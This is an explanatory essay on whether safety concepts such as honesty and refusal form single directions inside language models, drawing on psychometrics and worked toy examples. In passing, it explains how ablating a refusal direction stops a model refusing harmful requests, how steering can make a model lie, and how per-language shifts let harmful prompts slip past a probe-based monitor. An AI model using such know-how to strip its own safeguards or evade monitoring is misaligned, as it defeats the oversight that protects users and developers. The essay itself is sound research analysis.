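# Whether Safety Concepts Inside Language Models Are Unidimensional Constructs

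## How safety concepts are read and changed inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers. Safety researchers read these numbers to judge whether a model is being honest or is about to refuse a request, and change them to alter its behaviour. Their tools usually reduce a concept to a single quantity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), for instance, describes a method that produces one vector for "evil", one for sycophancy (insincere flattery) and one for the tendency to make things up. Researchers can then measure a trait by how strongly its vector appears in the model's internal numbers.

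A tool can report one number for a model's honesty whether or not there is one property to measure. Similarly, a school can average a pupil's marks in French and carpentry, but the average doesn't measure any one ability. Psychometrics, the science of measuring traits that nobody can observe directly, uses the word "construct" for the attribute that a measurement is supposed to capture. A construct is unidimensional if a single unobserved quantity explains all the systematic variation in the responses. Psychometrics has formal tests for this, but applying them to a language model requires knowing what researchers measure inside it.

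### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each part as computing something from the vector and adding the result back to it. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. It has anywhere from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

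Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through linear maps and adds its output back, so adding a vector from outside is the same kind of operation the model already performs. This is some reason to expect simple linear tools to work. Individual coordinates need not mean anything, however, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream along with the matrices connected to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors in activation space that they take to represent a concept. They also have to decide where to look. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and found that some use the residual stream and others single attention heads, while some use the last token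 and others an average over all tokens.

### The standard tools in a two-number model

Suppose a model's residual stream holds just two numbers, a fact coordinate and a praise coordinate, both normally 5. The fact coordinate drops to 2 when the model states a known falsehood, and the praise coordinate drops to 2 when the model praises work it rates as poor. These values are made up, and real activations scatter widely, but every standard tool can be run on this example.

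| Answer | Activation (fact, praise) | Honesty score | After steering | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (5, 5) | 7.07 | (6.5, 6.5) | (0, 0) |
| Known falsehood | (2, 5) | 4.95 | (3.5, 6.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Insincere praise | (5, 2) | 4.95 | (6.5, 3.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |

To find an honesty direction, a researcher collects activations on honest and dishonest answers, averages each set, and subtracts the dishonest mean from the honest mean. If half the dishonest answers are falsehoods and half are insincere praise, their mean is (3.5, 3.5). The honest mean is (5, 5), so the difference v is (1.5, 1.5). Dividing v by its length, about 2.12, gives the difference-in-means direction u = (0.71, 0.71). The honesty score of an activation x is its dot product with u. This score is 7.07 for an honest answer and 4.95 for a dishonest answer of either kind.

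The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. With three falsehoods for every piece of insincere praise, the same model yields (2.25, 0.75), which points mostly along the fact coordinate. Anything else that tends to accompany dishonesty in the prompt set can also affect the direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied this problem with synthetic data in which they had set the true direction themselves. The further apart the two sets were relative to their scatter, the closer the recovered direction was to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

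Training a linear probe is another way to find a direction. The probe is a classifier with one weight per coordinate plus a constant, and training adjusts these until the weighted sum plus the constant is positive for honest activations and negative for the rest. In this example, weights of (1, 1) and a constant of −8.5 give 1.5 for honest answers and −1.5 for both kinds of dishonest ones. These weights point in the same direction as v, but with real data they often don't, because training uses whatever separates the examples, while v depends only on the averages.

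Steering means adding a multiple of a vector while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the falsehood at (2, 5) moves to (3.5, 6.5), and the probe now gives it 1.5, the same score as an honest answer. But the fact coordinate has moved only halfway from 2 to 5, and the praise coordinate, which needed no change, has risen from 5 to 6.5.

In real models, too, a direction that measures a concept accurately may work poorly for steering the model. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of finding a direction for utility (roughly, how desirable a situation is) in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, gave the most accurate readings, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's output little or not at all. Difference in means performed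 best across reading, steering and removal combined.

Ablation removes v from x by subtracting the projection of x on v, which leaves x − (x·u)u. Every answer in the table then scores zero for honesty, so the original detector can no longer tell them apart. But the three kinds of answer still sit at three different points, and a new probe could separate falsehoods from honest answers without error.

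Cosine similarity measures how closely the orientations of two vectors agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same orientation, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite orientations. The step from a falsehood to an honest answer is (3, 0), and the step from insincere praise to an honest answer is (0, 3). The cosine between these steps is 0, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with v. Researchers rely heavily on cosine similarity to compare directions, but it can mislead because even random directions have a cosine close to 0 when there are thousands of dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) raises this point against some earlier claims that unrelated concepts lie at right angles.

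The cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. Stretching the praise coordinate threefold lowers the cosine between v and (3, 0) from 0.71 to 0.32, even though a probe with its praise weight cut to a third gives the same scores as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The stretch multiplies one component of a steering vector but divides the matching component of a probe, so the two are different mathematical objects, even though they look alike in a computer's memory. Steering and ablation also use the same vector differently, since steering depends on its length and ablation depends only on its orientation.

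AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case (here, an honest answer) above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The honesty score from v gets 1.0 on this data. If a researcher had collected only falsehoods, their direction would follow the fact coordinate alone, and it would get 1.0 on falsehoods, 0.5 on insincere praise and 0.75 on an even mixture. Honesty is two things in this model by construction, so the perfect AUROC on the pooled data is not evidence that honesty is unidimensional.

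All these methods start from a concept that the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without one. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called SAE features, while using only a few at a time. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An SAE for the two-number model might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1) and write a falsehood as 2 of the first plus 5 of the second. If it also had a diagonal feature at (0.71, 0.71), it could write an honest answer as 7.07 of the diagonal alone, and a falsehood as 2.83 of the diagonal plus 3 of (0, 1). These amounts add up to less, which the usual training penalty favours, so the SAE can learn a feature that looks like "honesty" even though the model has two separate kinds of honesty.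 Wehner and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that an engineer may look for honesty among the SAE features and fail to find it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for reading and changing safety concepts are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify using a linear tool, without testing it.

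The phrase can refer to a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a concept can be read linearly, meaning that some probe separates the cases where the concept is present from those where it is absent. The strong claim is that each concept has one direction, so the same vector, apart from its length, leads from absence to presence in every context. If the strong claim is true, the projection onto that direction should track the property consistently across inputs, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) explains. The two-number model satisfies the weak claim but not the strong one, because one probe detects both kinds of dishonesty but the steps that correct them are at right angles to each other. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about real networks, that classes a linear classifier can separate need not have consistent directions usable for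 manipulation.

Elsewhere, the labels "weak" and "strong" often mark a different contrast. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) defines the weak claim as saying that some or many features are directions, and the strong claim as saying that all or nearly all of them are. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) use the same contrast in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, where they report much better support for the weak claim. This contrast doesn't settle whether a particular safety concept is a single direction. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against all features being directions, but refusal could still be a single direction.

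Chris Olah observes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the standard definition conflates the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly, meaning they add up when they occur together and scale with intensity. A concept could spread over several dimensions and still be linear in that sense. Olah considers linearity the more fundamental property and expects most interpretability work to need little change to accommodate multidimensional features. He may well be right about the field at large, but a monitor that outputs one number per concept relies on each concept being one-dimensional.

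The weak form is well supported, at least for particular concepts under particular definitions. The definition can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues review the case of a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Nobody knows in advance which of several definitions of honesty would best fit a given model's representations. Zou and colleagues, for example, distinguish truthfulness, where output matches the facts, from honesty, where output matches what the model believes.

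A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Lee and colleagues want papers to state whether they are claiming that the information is present or that later computation depends on it, because only an intervention can establish the latter. They also note that the mathematical results connecting reading and steering apply to a model's last layer, whereas experimenters mostly get their best probes and strongest steering in the middle layers. These proofs therefore do not cover the layers where safety researchers usually work.

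### How the one-direction habit arose

Researchers have treated meanings as directions since at least 2013, when they noticed that the vector from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the one from "man" to "woman". Zou and colleagues did the most to extend this approach to safety concepts. In 2023, they found an honesty vector by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be honest and to lie. The vector distinguished the two in new examples with over 90% accuracy. They used it as a lie detector, and also added it to activations to make a lying model honest or subtracted it to make an honest one lie. The detector also fired when the model was only considering the consequences of lying. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues claimed that one direction controls whether a chat model refuses, so that removing it largely stops the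 model refusing harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Later work disputes this. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

Steering and monitoring both depend on whether a safety concept has a single dimension. In steering, a developer adds or removes one vector to change a whole trait. In monitoring, a developer tracks one score during training or conversation and intervenes when it moves. Anthropic used its persona vectors for both, and found that steering against a bad trait after training suppressed it but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. If honesty in a real model resembles the two-number case, steering with one vector will only partly correct each kind of dishonesty, and a monitor built from examples of false statements will miss insincere praise entirely.

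## Unidimensionality and measurement invariance

In the two-number model, honesty was two things by design. Nobody can look up whether honesty is one thing or several in a real model, so researchers have to infer it from how the model's answers or activations vary. Psychologists have had this problem since at least 1904, when Charles Spearman tried to work out whether one general intelligence lay behind people's scores on different mental tests. The usual approach is to give many items to many test-takers, which can be people or language models, and study which scores rise and fall together. An item is one question, prompt or test case that yields one scored response.

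*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute that is assumed to be reflected in test performance. The definition does not specify whether the attribute has a single dimension, which is a statistical question.

### The one-factor model

The simplest model of a test with one construct behind it is

xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a test-taker's score on item i, and θ is the unobserved latent variable, or factor. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on the factor, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If the items and the factor have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, λᵢ is the correlation between item i and the factor.

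The model also assumes local independence, meaning that items are uncorrelated among test-takers with the same θ. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom compares this to smoking, yellow fingers and lung cancer. Yellow fingers and lung cancer are correlated in the population but, in this idealized example, not among smokers alone or non-smokers alone. Under local independence, the correlation between any two items must equal the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4, and any other value means that something besides θ connects them.

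Many safety tests score each item as pass or fail, so a straight line fits badly. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. In the two-parameter model, the probability of passing is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difficulty b is the trait level θ at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Suppose "passing" means refusing a harmful request, with a = 2 and b = 1. A model refuses 12% of the time if its θ is 0, 50% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. If every item has the same discrimination, this becomes the Rasch model, in which raising a test-taker's ability has the same effect as lowering the difficulty of every item by the same amount.

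### Testing for one factor

Suppose the items are six harmful requests, three about weapons and three about fraud, and a researcher scores how firmly each of many language models refuses them. Scores on two requests about the same topic correlate at 0.6. Scores on a weapons request and a fraud request correlate at 0.3 in a "loosely linked" version of the test and at 0.5 in a "tightly linked" version.

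A single factor can't produce the correlations in either version. If it did, multiplying the correlation between two weapons requests by the correlation between two fraud requests would give the same result as pairing each weapons request with a fraud request and multiplying those two correlations. The same-topic product is 0.36, but the cross-topic product is 0.09 in the loosely linked version and 0.25 in the tightly linked one. Spearman used this kind of check, but with real data the products never match exactly, so researchers need a way to judge how large a difference is enough to reject a single factor.

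Most methods start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of uncorrelated weighted sums of the items and add up to the number of items. In this example, the largest is the variance of the evenly weighted sum of all six items and equals 1 + 2(0.6) + 3r, where r is the correlation between topics. The next is the variance of the contrast between weapons and fraud and equals 1 + 2(0.6) − 3r. The other four are 0.4 each. The table shows the results of the main checks, assuming a sample large enough that chance doesn't matter.

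| Check | Loosely linked (r = 0.3) | Tightly linked (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second eigenvalues | 3.1 and 1.3 | 3.7 and 0.7 |
| Ratio of first to second | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Factors found by parallel analysis | 2 | 1 |
| RMSEA of a one-factor model | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CFI of a one-factor model | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between a weapons factor and a fraud factor | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Omega-hierarchical | 0.58 | 0.81 |

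A popular rule of thumb is that a ratio above 3 between the first and second eigenvalues indicates one dimension. *Analyzing the psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 using item response theory* applies this rule to a depression questionnaire. The version with tightly linked topics passes easily, even though it still contains two topics. The rule can also fail in the other direction. If six items all correlate at 0.16, they fit one factor perfectly, but their first two eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.84, a ratio of only 2.1. The rule is still in use in 2026, although Hattie's *Methodology Review* noted in 1985 that the psychologist who suggested the ratio gave no reasons for it.

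This happens with real tests too. In *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations*, the ratio was 4.22, which the researchers took as evidence of a single strong dimension, but they needed models with seven or more factors to get an acceptable fit.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those expected by chance. *Selecting optimal screening items for delirium* describes a common version. The researcher shuffles each item's responses among the test-takers, which removes any real correlation between items, and computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled data. After many repetitions, the researcher counts how many real eigenvalues exceed the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones. Unlike the ratio, this method accounts for sample size.

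Shuffled eigenvalues cluster around 1, so the tightly linked version's second eigenvalue of 0.7 is too small to count as a second factor. In the loosely linked version, 1.3 counts if there are hundreds of test-takers, but with a few dozen, chance alone can produce a value that large. This is a serious limitation for language models because there are far fewer of them to test than people. *Searching for G*, which re-examines an intelligence test, warns that parallel analysis can hide real sources of variation behind one factor.

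Another approach is to fit the one-factor model and measure how badly it misses. The chi-square statistic (χ²) does this, but it grows with sample size, so with enough test-takers researchers end up rejecting every simple model. Fit indices correct for that. RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is the misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df(N − 1))]

N is the number of test-takers, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of loadings, here 15 − 6 = 9. CFI (comparative fit index) instead compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate at all:

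CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline, and both formulas treat a negative χ² − df as zero. By the depression study's cutoffs, an RMSEA up to 0.08 and a CFI of at least 0.90 are acceptable. On the tightly linked version, the one-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.12, which fails, and a CFI of 0.95, which passes. The CFI is high because the items correlate so strongly that the baseline, which assumes no correlations, fits very badly.

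*Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample* reports almost the same conflict in data from 5,983 people, with a CFI of 0.97 and an RMSEA of 0.107. A two-factor model fitted better, but its factors correlated above 0.9, so the researchers kept one factor and assumed that any departure from unidimensionality was negligible. That seems defensible, but it was a judgement call because the fit indices were inconclusive.

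Researchers can also look at the correlations that the model fails to reproduce. *A Psychosocial Adjustment Measure for Persons With Upper Limb Amputation* treats a leftover correlation above 0.2 as a breach of local independence. The best one-factor model leaves a correlation of 0.18 between requests on the same topic in the loosely linked version and 0.06 in the tightly linked version, so a researcher using this cut-off would flag neither.

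Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory analysis, every item may load on every factor, and the researcher must choose among infinitely many sets of loadings that fit equally well. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items load on which factor. A confirmatory model with a weapons factor and a fraud factor fits both versions of the example exactly, but a researcher who doesn't think of that grouping won't find it. If the researcher instead split the tightly linked items into two sets, each with requests on both topics, the two factors would correlate almost perfectly and the test would appear to have one dimension.

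Held-out prediction is closer to how machine-learning researchers usually compare models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used it in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* to analyse 81 language models' responses to HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. They hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted IRT models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. Extra dimensions improve these predictions only if they capture structure that carries over to new responses, so this method guards against overfitting.

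A one-dimensional model can predict badly only because its curve has the wrong shape, so poor predictions don't prove that there is more than one dimension. When Stewart and colleagues gave their one-dimensional model a minimum chance of passing, its predictions improved a lot, though models with several dimensions still predicted better. The wrong curve can also create false factors in ordinary factor analysis. Hattie explains that if a researcher fits straight lines to pass/fail items, very easy and very hard items can appear to measure something different from the rest, even when all the items measure one trait.

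Cronbach's alpha does not show whether a test measures one thing, though papers often report it as evidence that it does. Alpha depends only on the number of items and the ratio of their average covariance to their average variance. In the six-item example, alpha would be 0.65 even if weapons and fraud scores were uncorrelated. Hattie cites a ten-item test with five separate factors and an alpha of 0.81.

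### Bifactor models and essential unidimensionality

The tightly linked version is awkward because both answers are partly right. The six items do have a lot in common, and the two topics do differ. A bifactor model allows for both:

xᵢ = cᵢg + aᵢfₖ + εᵢ

Every item loads on a general factor g and on a factor fₖ for its own topic, and all the factors are uncorrelated. In the loosely linked version, each item loads 0.55 on g and 0.55 on fₖ. In the tightly linked version, each item loads 0.71 on g and 0.32 on fₖ.

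Omega-hierarchical (ωₕ) is the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (Σcᵢ)² / variance of the total score

The variance of the total is the sum of all 36 entries in the correlation matrix. In the loosely linked version, the general factor contributes 10.8 of the total variance of 18.6, so ωₕ is 0.58. In the tightly linked version, it contributes 18 of 22.2, so ωₕ is 0.81. *Development of the short Creative Expression Interest Scale* uses a cut-off of 0.70, and by that standard only the tightly linked total can be treated as one score.

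Even these figures assume that weapons items and fraud items depend equally on the general factor. Revelle and Condon point out in *unidim* that a proper hierarchical solution requires at least three groups. With only two, the data determine the product of the general loadings across topics but not the individual loadings, so weapons items could depend more on the general factor and fraud items less without changing the correlations.

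Psychometricians call a test "essentially unidimensional" if it has exactly one major dimension and any minor ones are negligible. William Stout introduced the idea because almost no real test is strictly unidimensional. Revelle and Condon go further and argue that the useful question is always how well one factor fits rather than whether it fits perfectly.

Whether you can ignore a minor dimension depends on what you want the score for. Because the factors are highly correlated, the total score is a reasonable way to rank models by overall refusal. But the weapons and fraud factors correlate at 0.83, so about 30% of the variance in each is independent of the other. Someone who used only a weapons test to judge how a model handles fraud would miss that 30% of the variance in the fraud factor.

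### Measurement invariance

A test can be unidimensional in every group and still be unsuitable for comparing the groups. Measurement invariance means that a measure relates to its construct in the same way in every group. Formally, F(x | θ, v) = F(x | θ), which means that the distribution of scores x at a given trait level θ does not depend on the group v.

Researchers usually test for this in steps, using the factor model with an intercept τᵢ added, which is the expected score on the item when θ is zero:

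xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

Configural invariance requires only that the same items load on the same factors in each group. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so a one-unit increase in the trait changes an item's expected score by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Without it, a difference in average scores may not reflect a difference in the trait. If only a few items have loadings or intercepts that differ between groups, researchers can let those vary and base the comparison on the other items, an approach called partial invariance.

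Personality questionnaires for people fail at the configural step when language models take them. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted, and that their answers did not form the five factors that people's answers do. A model's extraversion score on these tests is therefore not comparable with a person's. Translating a questionnaire raises the same concern about comparing groups of people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) notes that psychometricians treat a translated questionnaire as a separate instrument until they have tested its invariance.

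A failure of scalar invariance is easy to miss in a probe. Suppose a probe flags any prompt that scores above 1, and that scores for harmful and harmless prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.5. In language A, harmful prompts average 2 and harmless ones average 0. In language B, both averages are 1.2 lower. In language C, harmless prompts still average 0, but harmful ones average only 1.

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | Harmful prompts detected | False alarms |
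|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| B | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 34% | under 0.001% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |

AUROC is the same in languages A and B because it depends only on how harmful and harmless prompts rank against each other within a language. Yet the monitor misses two-thirds of the harmful prompts in B. In the factor model, with θ = 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, B has the same loading as A (2) but a different intercept. C has the same intercept as A but half the loading, which lowers its AUROC. A researcher who reports AUROC separately for each language will therefore notice problems like C's but overlook problems like B's.

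The shift is easy to fix once someone finds it, since setting the alarm threshold to −0.2 in language B restores the 98%. Pooling the languages before computing AUROC makes the shift slightly easier to notice. With equal numbers of prompts from A and B, AUROC falls to 0.97, because harmful prompts in B are now also compared with harmless ones in A. But most people would consider 0.97 excellent and probably wouldn't suspect that one language has lost most of its protection.

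Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item. An item has DIF if test-takers from different groups with the same level of the trait score differently on it. Suppose a request has a discrimination of 2 in both groups, but a difficulty of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Models with θ = 1.5 then refuse it 73% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second. Groups can differ in their average trait level without any DIF, so the comparison must be between test-takers at the same level.

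The standard Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by estimated ability and compares the groups within each band. The ability estimate normally comes from the same test, which causes two problems. If every item is harder for one group by the same amount, that group's estimates are lower and no item looks unusual. If the test measures several abilities, groups with different strengths remain unmatched on each ability even when their total scores match. Stewart and colleagues flagged items that seemed to work differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but most were no longer flagged after matching on narrower scores. This fits the second problem, though matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers.

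### What makes a measure valid

A test that has one factor and is invariant across groups might still not measure what its title says it measures. According to Hattie, a test that draws on two abilities can count as unidimensional if every item draws on both, as arithmetic word problems draw on reading and calculation. Similarly, if every harmful prompt in a probe's training set is also rudely worded, harm and rudeness will look like a single factor.

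The result also depends on who takes the test. Hattie discusses a set of ten items that test ten different abilities, each at the level of a different school grade. If ten average children from grades 1 to 10 took the test, their answers would probably form a perfect scale, because older children do better at everything. A sample of language models ranging from very weak to very strong could produce one factor for much the same reason.

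One of the two main accounts of what validity requires comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who hold that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to things we can observe. They imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, and with how tense their friends consider them. The scores do not correlate with social class or career goals, which counts against the idea that the test measures academic ambition. No single result settles whether a test is valid, and validity comes in degrees.

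On this view, high correlations among the items are evidence only if the theory predicts them, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can even lower validity. People also have to agree on the theory. If one researcher takes aggression to mean physical attacks and another includes repressed hostility, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test works. Researchers who disagree about whether insincere praise is dishonest will have the same problem when they judge an honesty probe.

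*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes mercury expand, whatever else its readings correlate with. A measure that tracks its target only through a third factor fails this definition, though it might pass a test based on a network of correlations.

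The weakness of the causal account of validity is that it requires a causal explanation psychologists can rarely give. Borsboom tried for years to explain how abstract traits such as general intelligence and neuroticism could cause answers to particular questions, and later conceded that he could not. The network approach has a practical weakness too. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers test the networks that Cronbach and Meehl called for.

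A good one-factor fit doesn't establish a common cause. Symptoms of depression, for example, may occur together because they affect each other, as when poor sleep makes people tired and tiredness affects their mood. Borsboom notes that if every item influences every other equally, the resulting data are statistically equivalent to data from a Rasch model. No analysis of the responses alone could then distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. A researcher would have to change one item and see whether the others change too.

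Researchers can do that kind of experiment on language models, which makes Borsboom's condition more practical for models than for people, though still not trivial. A probe's score is calculated from activations, so something in them always causes it, but that something may not be honesty. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticize the habit of taking a geometric quantity and renaming it as a concept. They show that, under standard assumptions, representations learned without labels can be rotated as freely as the residual stream, so a given coordinate may mix the concept with topic, style or length. Labelled examples remove some of this freedom, but style or length may still differ between the labelled sets.

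A factor also describes differences among test-takers, and need not correspond to anything inside any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make this point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. So finding that 80 language models differ along one refusal factor wouldn't show that any of them has a single refusal direction, and finding several factors across models wouldn't rule out a single direction in each.

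### Reflective constructs and composites

So far we have assumed that the construct causes the item scores. Psychometricians call such constructs reflective. A composite is instead determined by its items, as a sum of different things that someone decided to add up. Socioeconomic status, for instance, usually combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status on this measure, but no separate quantity called status raises their income and education together.

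Items in a composite don't have to correlate, so a low omega-hierarchical doesn't count against one. An overall safety score may be a sensible way to rank models for some purposes, as Stewart and colleagues accept, but it can't show that the higher-ranked model is safer in any particular respect. It is a mistake to treat a composite as a cause. Borsboom (2006) accuses personality researchers of doing this with principal components analysis, which constructs weighted sums of the observed scores. They often found five components and then described them as biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour, which the method cannot show.

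Researchers also choose the weights in a composite, whereas they have to discover the loadings of a reflective construct. The honesty direction in the two-number model had the weights of a composite, since they changed with the researcher's mix of prompts.

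## What counts as one component inside a model

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. Stewart and colleagues had such a table because 81 models answered the same prompts. Activations don't come in a table like this, so a researcher who wants to know whether honesty is one thing inside a model first has to choose what the rows and columns represent.

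### Test-takers and items

There are too few models to serve as the test-takers, although they are the obvious choice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 240-item questionnaire given to 25 models. Its five factors held up when the researchers split the data in half, but when they left out OpenAI's four models, one factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. The problem is worse with activations, because models differ in how many coordinates their activations have, and the twelfth coordinate in one model has nothing to do with the twelfth in another. Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training, mostly share their coordinates. But each is a slightly altered version of the one before, so a hundred checkpoints provide far less information than a hundred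 independent test-takers would.

When studying the inside of a single model, it is better to treat prompts as the test-takers, because each prompt yields an activation and a researcher can collect thousands. The trait level θ is how harmful a request is, or how dishonest an answer is. An item could be the score from a probe trained on one dataset, the projection onto a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, or the strength of one SAE feature.

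Treating probe scores as test items fits the formulas but fits the ideas behind them less well. A pupil answers an exam question, whereas a researcher computes a probe score as a weighted sum and can invent as many of these sums as they like. Two probes also read the same activation, so any noise in it affects both scores, which breaks local independence even if there is only one concept.

The choice of prompts matters too. In the two-number model, the fact and praise directions are at right angles. But if every test prompt tempts the model either to lie and flatter at once or to do neither, the two scores rise and fall together, and factor analysis finds one factor. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions, while the correlation between scores also depends on how the activations are spread. (Mahalanobis cosine similarity is a variant that takes this spread into account.)

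### Four meanings of "one component"

A researcher who says that a concept is one component inside a model could mean any of four things:

- Detection: one direction is enough to detect the concept.
- Agreement: directions from different datasets coincide.
- Control: one intervention controls the behaviour.
- No remainder: after the researcher removes one direction, no other direction keeps its effect.

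These can disagree even in tiny models. Suppose three models each have two coordinates, and both are 0 for a harmless request.

| Model | Weapons request | Fraud request | Model refuses if | Detection | Agreement | Control | No remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | either coordinate exceeds 0.4 | yes | no | no | no |
| Summed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | the coordinates total more than 0.4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
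| Duplicated | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | either coordinate exceeds 0.4 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In all three models, the difference in means over both topics points along u = (0.71, 0.71) and detects every harmful request. Ablating u turns a weapons request in the first two models into (0.5, −0.5). These coordinates sum to 0, so the summed model complies, but the separate model still refuses because one coordinate is above 0.4. No single ablation stops all refusals in the separate model, because any that brings weapons requests down to 0.4 leaves fraud requests at 0.6 or more. In the duplicated model, ablating u stops all refusals. But adding (1, −1), which the ablation doesn't remove because it is at right angles to u, makes the model refuse again.

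The conclusion also depends on the kind of intervention. Adding u to a harmless request makes even the separate model refuse, so a researcher who only added vectors would conclude that one direction controls refusal.

Control is also possible without detection, if later layers respond to a coordinate that stays at 0 on all ordinary prompts. This may happen with function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as finding antonyms. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined ten cases where such a vector steered the model but a standard decoder couldn't read the answer from the activations. A more flexible probe could read the answer in five of them, but every decoder the researchers tried failed on the other five. Successful control can also be misleading. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a set of directions that steered three models towards correct verdicts on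 arithmetic, but a probe on those directions predicted the true answer no better than chance, even though it predicted the model's own verdict perfectly.

As Zou and colleagues found with utility, the best detector of truthfulness is not the best steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters:

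w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference in means, while a small λ gives a probe that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But as a steering vector for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means, at the same level of disruption to unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

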